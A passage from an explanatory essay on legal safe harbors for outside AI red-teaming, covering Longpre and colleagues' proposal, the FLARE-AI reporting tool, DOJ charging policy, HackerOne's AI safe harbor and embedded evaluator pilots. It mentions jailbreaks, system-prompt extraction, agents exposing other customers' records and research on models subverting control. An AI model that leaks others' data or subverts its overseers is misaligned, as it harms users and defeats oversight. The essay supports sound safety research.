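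Under the promise on accounts, called a technical safe harbor, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It would promise not to restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests. It would also offer an access program with independent review, hear appeals against suspensions, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalized.

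In return, researchers would accept conditions like those that already apply in software security:

- They test only the systems that the company has opened to testing.
- They report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
- They do not disrupt the service, destroy data or harm other users.
- They do not intentionally open other people's data. If a flaw exposes such data, they stop, report it at once and delete their copies.

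The last condition matters most in case D. A researcher who suspects that an agent will reveal other customers' records is not allowed to collect those records to prove it. She could ask the company for two test accounts and try to reach one account's records from the other.

The proposal would cover research into any behavior that the company's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and misinformation. Existing safe harbors mostly covered traditional security problems, such as getting into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company should not be the only judge of research that may embarrass it, and Longpre and colleagues consider changing this arrangement the most important condition of the legal promise.

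They suggest two ways to decide whose accounts deserve protection. A company could let universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance, with each organization responsible for misuse of its own access keys. Or it could review suspensions afterwards. Researchers would register their names, affiliations, topics and timetable beforehand, and the company would check a flagged account against that record. Ideally, an impartial reviewer would hear any appeal within about 30 days.

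Registration makes it easier to distinguish good-faith researchers from fraudsters, but it favors people affiliated with institutions. One proposed check is whether the account belongs to a recognized academic or research organization. The only case that Longpre and colleagues describe in detail is Midjourney's suspension of an artist, who might have failed that check.

OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to "academic model safety research," although the authors still found its scope ambiguous. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre et al., 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testers.

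### Reporting what a test finds

Protection often depends on reporting a flaw properly, so researchers need to know where to send their reports. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by some of the same researchers, addressed this problem. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built on that work by comparing 12 reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025.

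Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel applied to which flaw. The bug bounty programs surveyed at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reward people for reporting vulnerabilities. Google handles complaints about a model's content elsewhere, and OpenAI has a separate form for them. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. There is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so a researcher who jailbreaks several models with the same prompt usually has to tell each company herself.

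FLARE-AI is also the name of the free reporting tool that the group built. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw, has six required questions, and can send one report to several companies and public databases. It does not store reports by default, so it does not create a central collection of working attacks that someone could steal.

Testers still face legal risk even with better reporting forms, and Longpre, Zhu and colleagues say that safe harbors remain essential. Their hardest example is child sexual abuse material, which can be a crime to possess for any purpose. A tester who saves an image to prove that a filter failed may break the law, and may break it again by submitting the image. FLARE-AI asks about such material at the start and directs people to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

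### The Justice Department's policy on research

The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy gives researchers some protection from federal prosecution. For the first time, it directed prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research (Proskauer, *DOJ Revises Policy for CFAA Prosecution to Reflect Developments in Web Scraping*, 2022).

Under the definition, the person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability," and must work in a way designed to avoid harm. She must also use what she learns primarily to promote the security or safety of that kind of device or service, or of its users. The policy's example of bad faith is looking for flaws in order to extort the owner. Proskauer expects some motives to fall between good and bad faith.

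Testing whether a jailbreak can get malicious code out of a model fits this definition fairly well, but testing for bias may not. A chatbot that rates job applicants lower when they have foreign names treats them unfairly, but nobody can use that fault to break into anything. The same is true of a model that writes racist jokes. A researcher could argue that unfair treatment affects users' safety, but under the policy, safety is relevant only to how she uses the results. She must still have been looking for a security flaw.

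Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research." HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other companies, had asked the department for guidance on AI systems. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) likewise complain that Congress encourages protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

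Bias researchers get more help from the policy's rule against charging people solely for breaking a public website's terms of use. Proskauer notes that the policy's examples include creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites, as researchers do to study discrimination. Bias researchers can also often test a model with ordinary questions that no guardrail blocks, which leaves little to accuse them of.

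Because the policy binds only federal prosecutors, a company can still sue a tester under the CFAA, and states can still prosecute her under their own laws, such as California's § 502. A later administration can also change the policy. The policy also gives weight to a clear cease-and-desist letter, so a provider that dislikes a tester's work can weaken her protection under the terms-of-use rule by sending her one.

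### What companies offered in 2026

HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research in January. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if third parties make claims against them. HackerOne says the safe harbor covers safety bypasses and unintended outputs, which would include most jailbreak tests and much bias research.

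The company cannot decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and it cannot withdraw protection from research that has already qualified. These terms provide much of the legal promise that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but the description doesn't cover appeals against account suspensions.

HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for conventional security research by default in new programs, but companies must opt in to the AI version. Opting in does not expand the list of systems open to testing, and the AI version covers only systems the company owns or controls. If a shop builds its chatbot on another provider's model, the shop can authorize tests of its own service but cannot promise that the model's provider will not object.

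Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but that does not mean it has adopted the AI safe harbor. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. Researchers may do only what they need to show that the flaw exists. They may publish, but Anthropic asks to coordinate the timing. OpenAI also invites good-faith vulnerability research and refers people to its bug bounty rules. It selects outside experts for a red-teaming network and chooses among them for each job, some for as little as five to ten hours a year.

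Late in 2026, both companies also let a few chosen organizations work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. METR publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto, though Anthropic can require redactions.

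METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence they are missing.

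OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people study whether models try to subvert attempts to control them. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

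| Arrangement | Who is covered | Who can publish | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's disclosure policy | Anyone looking for a reportable vulnerability by minimal means | The researcher, after coordinating the timing | Anthropic, by changing its policy |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Anyone testing an adopting company's listed AI systems in good faith | The researcher, under the program's disclosure rules | The company, through HackerOne, but not for research already done |
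| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff | METR, after redactions | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's embedded pilots | Staff of four chosen organizations | Each organization, after redactions and possible delays | Apollo's and Transluce's pilots end after a fixed period |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the program appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but praises the choice of organizations and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. Even before METR's team moved in, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. Gyges also thought METR was too small and too socially close to Anthropic to be independent,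 a concern based partly on METR's disclosure of its staff's ties to AI companies.

The evaluators' contracts authorize their access, as long as they stay within the agreed scope. They also see internal evidence that no customer could get from a chatbot. But they investigate questions agreed with the company, several of which, such as whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, are unrelated to jailbreaks. Outsiders, whom these contracts do not protect, are still needed to find flaws that nobody had thought to look for.

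### Objections to a safe harbor

In response to the concern that attackers would pose as researchers, Longpre and colleagues say that the legal promise depends on a person's conduct, not their job title. A fraudster who used a jailbroken model to rob people would fail its conditions in court because he had not avoided harm or reported a flaw. The promise about account suspensions is easier to abuse. If a provider hesitates to suspend someone who claims to be a researcher, an attacker gains time to do damage that a later finding of bad faith would not undo. Registration reduces that risk, and a provider could still block the most dangerous answers while it reviews an account. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off needs more empirical study.

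A 90-day delay before publication suits ordinary software because the maker can usually write a patch in that time. But an AI provider may block one wording of a jailbreak within days and remain vulnerable to others, and it cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Publishing a working prompt after 90 days may therefore help attackers more than publishing an ordinary bug would. A researcher could instead describe the weakness and how often the attack worked, and give the exact prompt only to the affected companies and to other researchers who need to check the results. A safe harbor could require this for the most dangerous subjects. But an indefinite ban on publishing anything would let a provider hide a flaw by never fixing it.

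Someone must still judge whether a researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne tells companies and researchers to try to agree and, if they cannot, to refer to best practices, but it does not name anyone to settle the dispute. An independent reviewer would be quicker and cheaper than a court, and would have less reason to protect the company's reputation than the company itself.

Some cases would be difficult for any reviewer. OpenEvidence accused a competitor's chief medical officer of trying to extract its system prompt. He would have little claim to a safe harbor if he wanted the prompt for a rival product, but a competitor that reported a dangerous flaw and kept no secrets might deserve one. A newspaper that tests whether a model repeats its articles is gathering evidence against the provider, but the public may benefit from the results. Longpre and colleagues' rule against restricting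 research because it hurts the company would help the newspaper, while a definition of good-faith testing limited to improving security might not.

Providers have their own reason to be cautious, because a friendly tester's report led to the June 2026 order against Anthropic. A safe harbor between a company and a researcher cannot stop a government from acting on the researcher's findings.

### If jailbreaking is not hacking at all

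If courts count only bypassing authentication as unauthorized access, as Kerr proposes, the professor who jailbreaks a chatbot from her own account does not violate the CFAA. The Copyright Office's reasons for refusing a research exemption suggest that Section 1201 probably does not cover her prompts either. She would then need the legal promise less, but it would still be useful because her provider could sue for breach of contract, and some state and foreign laws depend more on the owner's consent than the CFAA does. Until an appeals court decides the question, she also risks having to pay for the lawsuit that settles it.

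Some tests would remain legally risky even under Kerr's rule. A researcher who returns after a clear ban is in case B, and one who gets an agent to open a stranger's records is in case D. Only permission from the provider or the company running the agent would clearly protect them.

The promise on accounts would matter as much as before, because a provider can close an account without showing that anyone hacked its systems. It may be the more valuable of the two promises for most testers, since there is better evidence of suspensions than of lawsuits.

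If courts instead hold that bypassing any guardrail is unauthorized access, the legal promise becomes essential. Good intentions would not make the professor's test lawful, and each provider could decide which critics may examine its product without committing a crime. Voluntary safe harbors would be a poor solution because providers would have less reason to offer one the more they had to hide. Congress could avoid this reliance on providers by writing an exception for good-faith research into the CFAA.

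Legislation is also the surest way to protect people who test whether image models produce child sexual abuse material, because no company can authorize anyone to possess it. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue clear guidelines for testing models that produce illegal content, with safe harbors where appropriate. Prosecutors could offer some protection sooner by adopting a policy, but a later administration could withdraw it.
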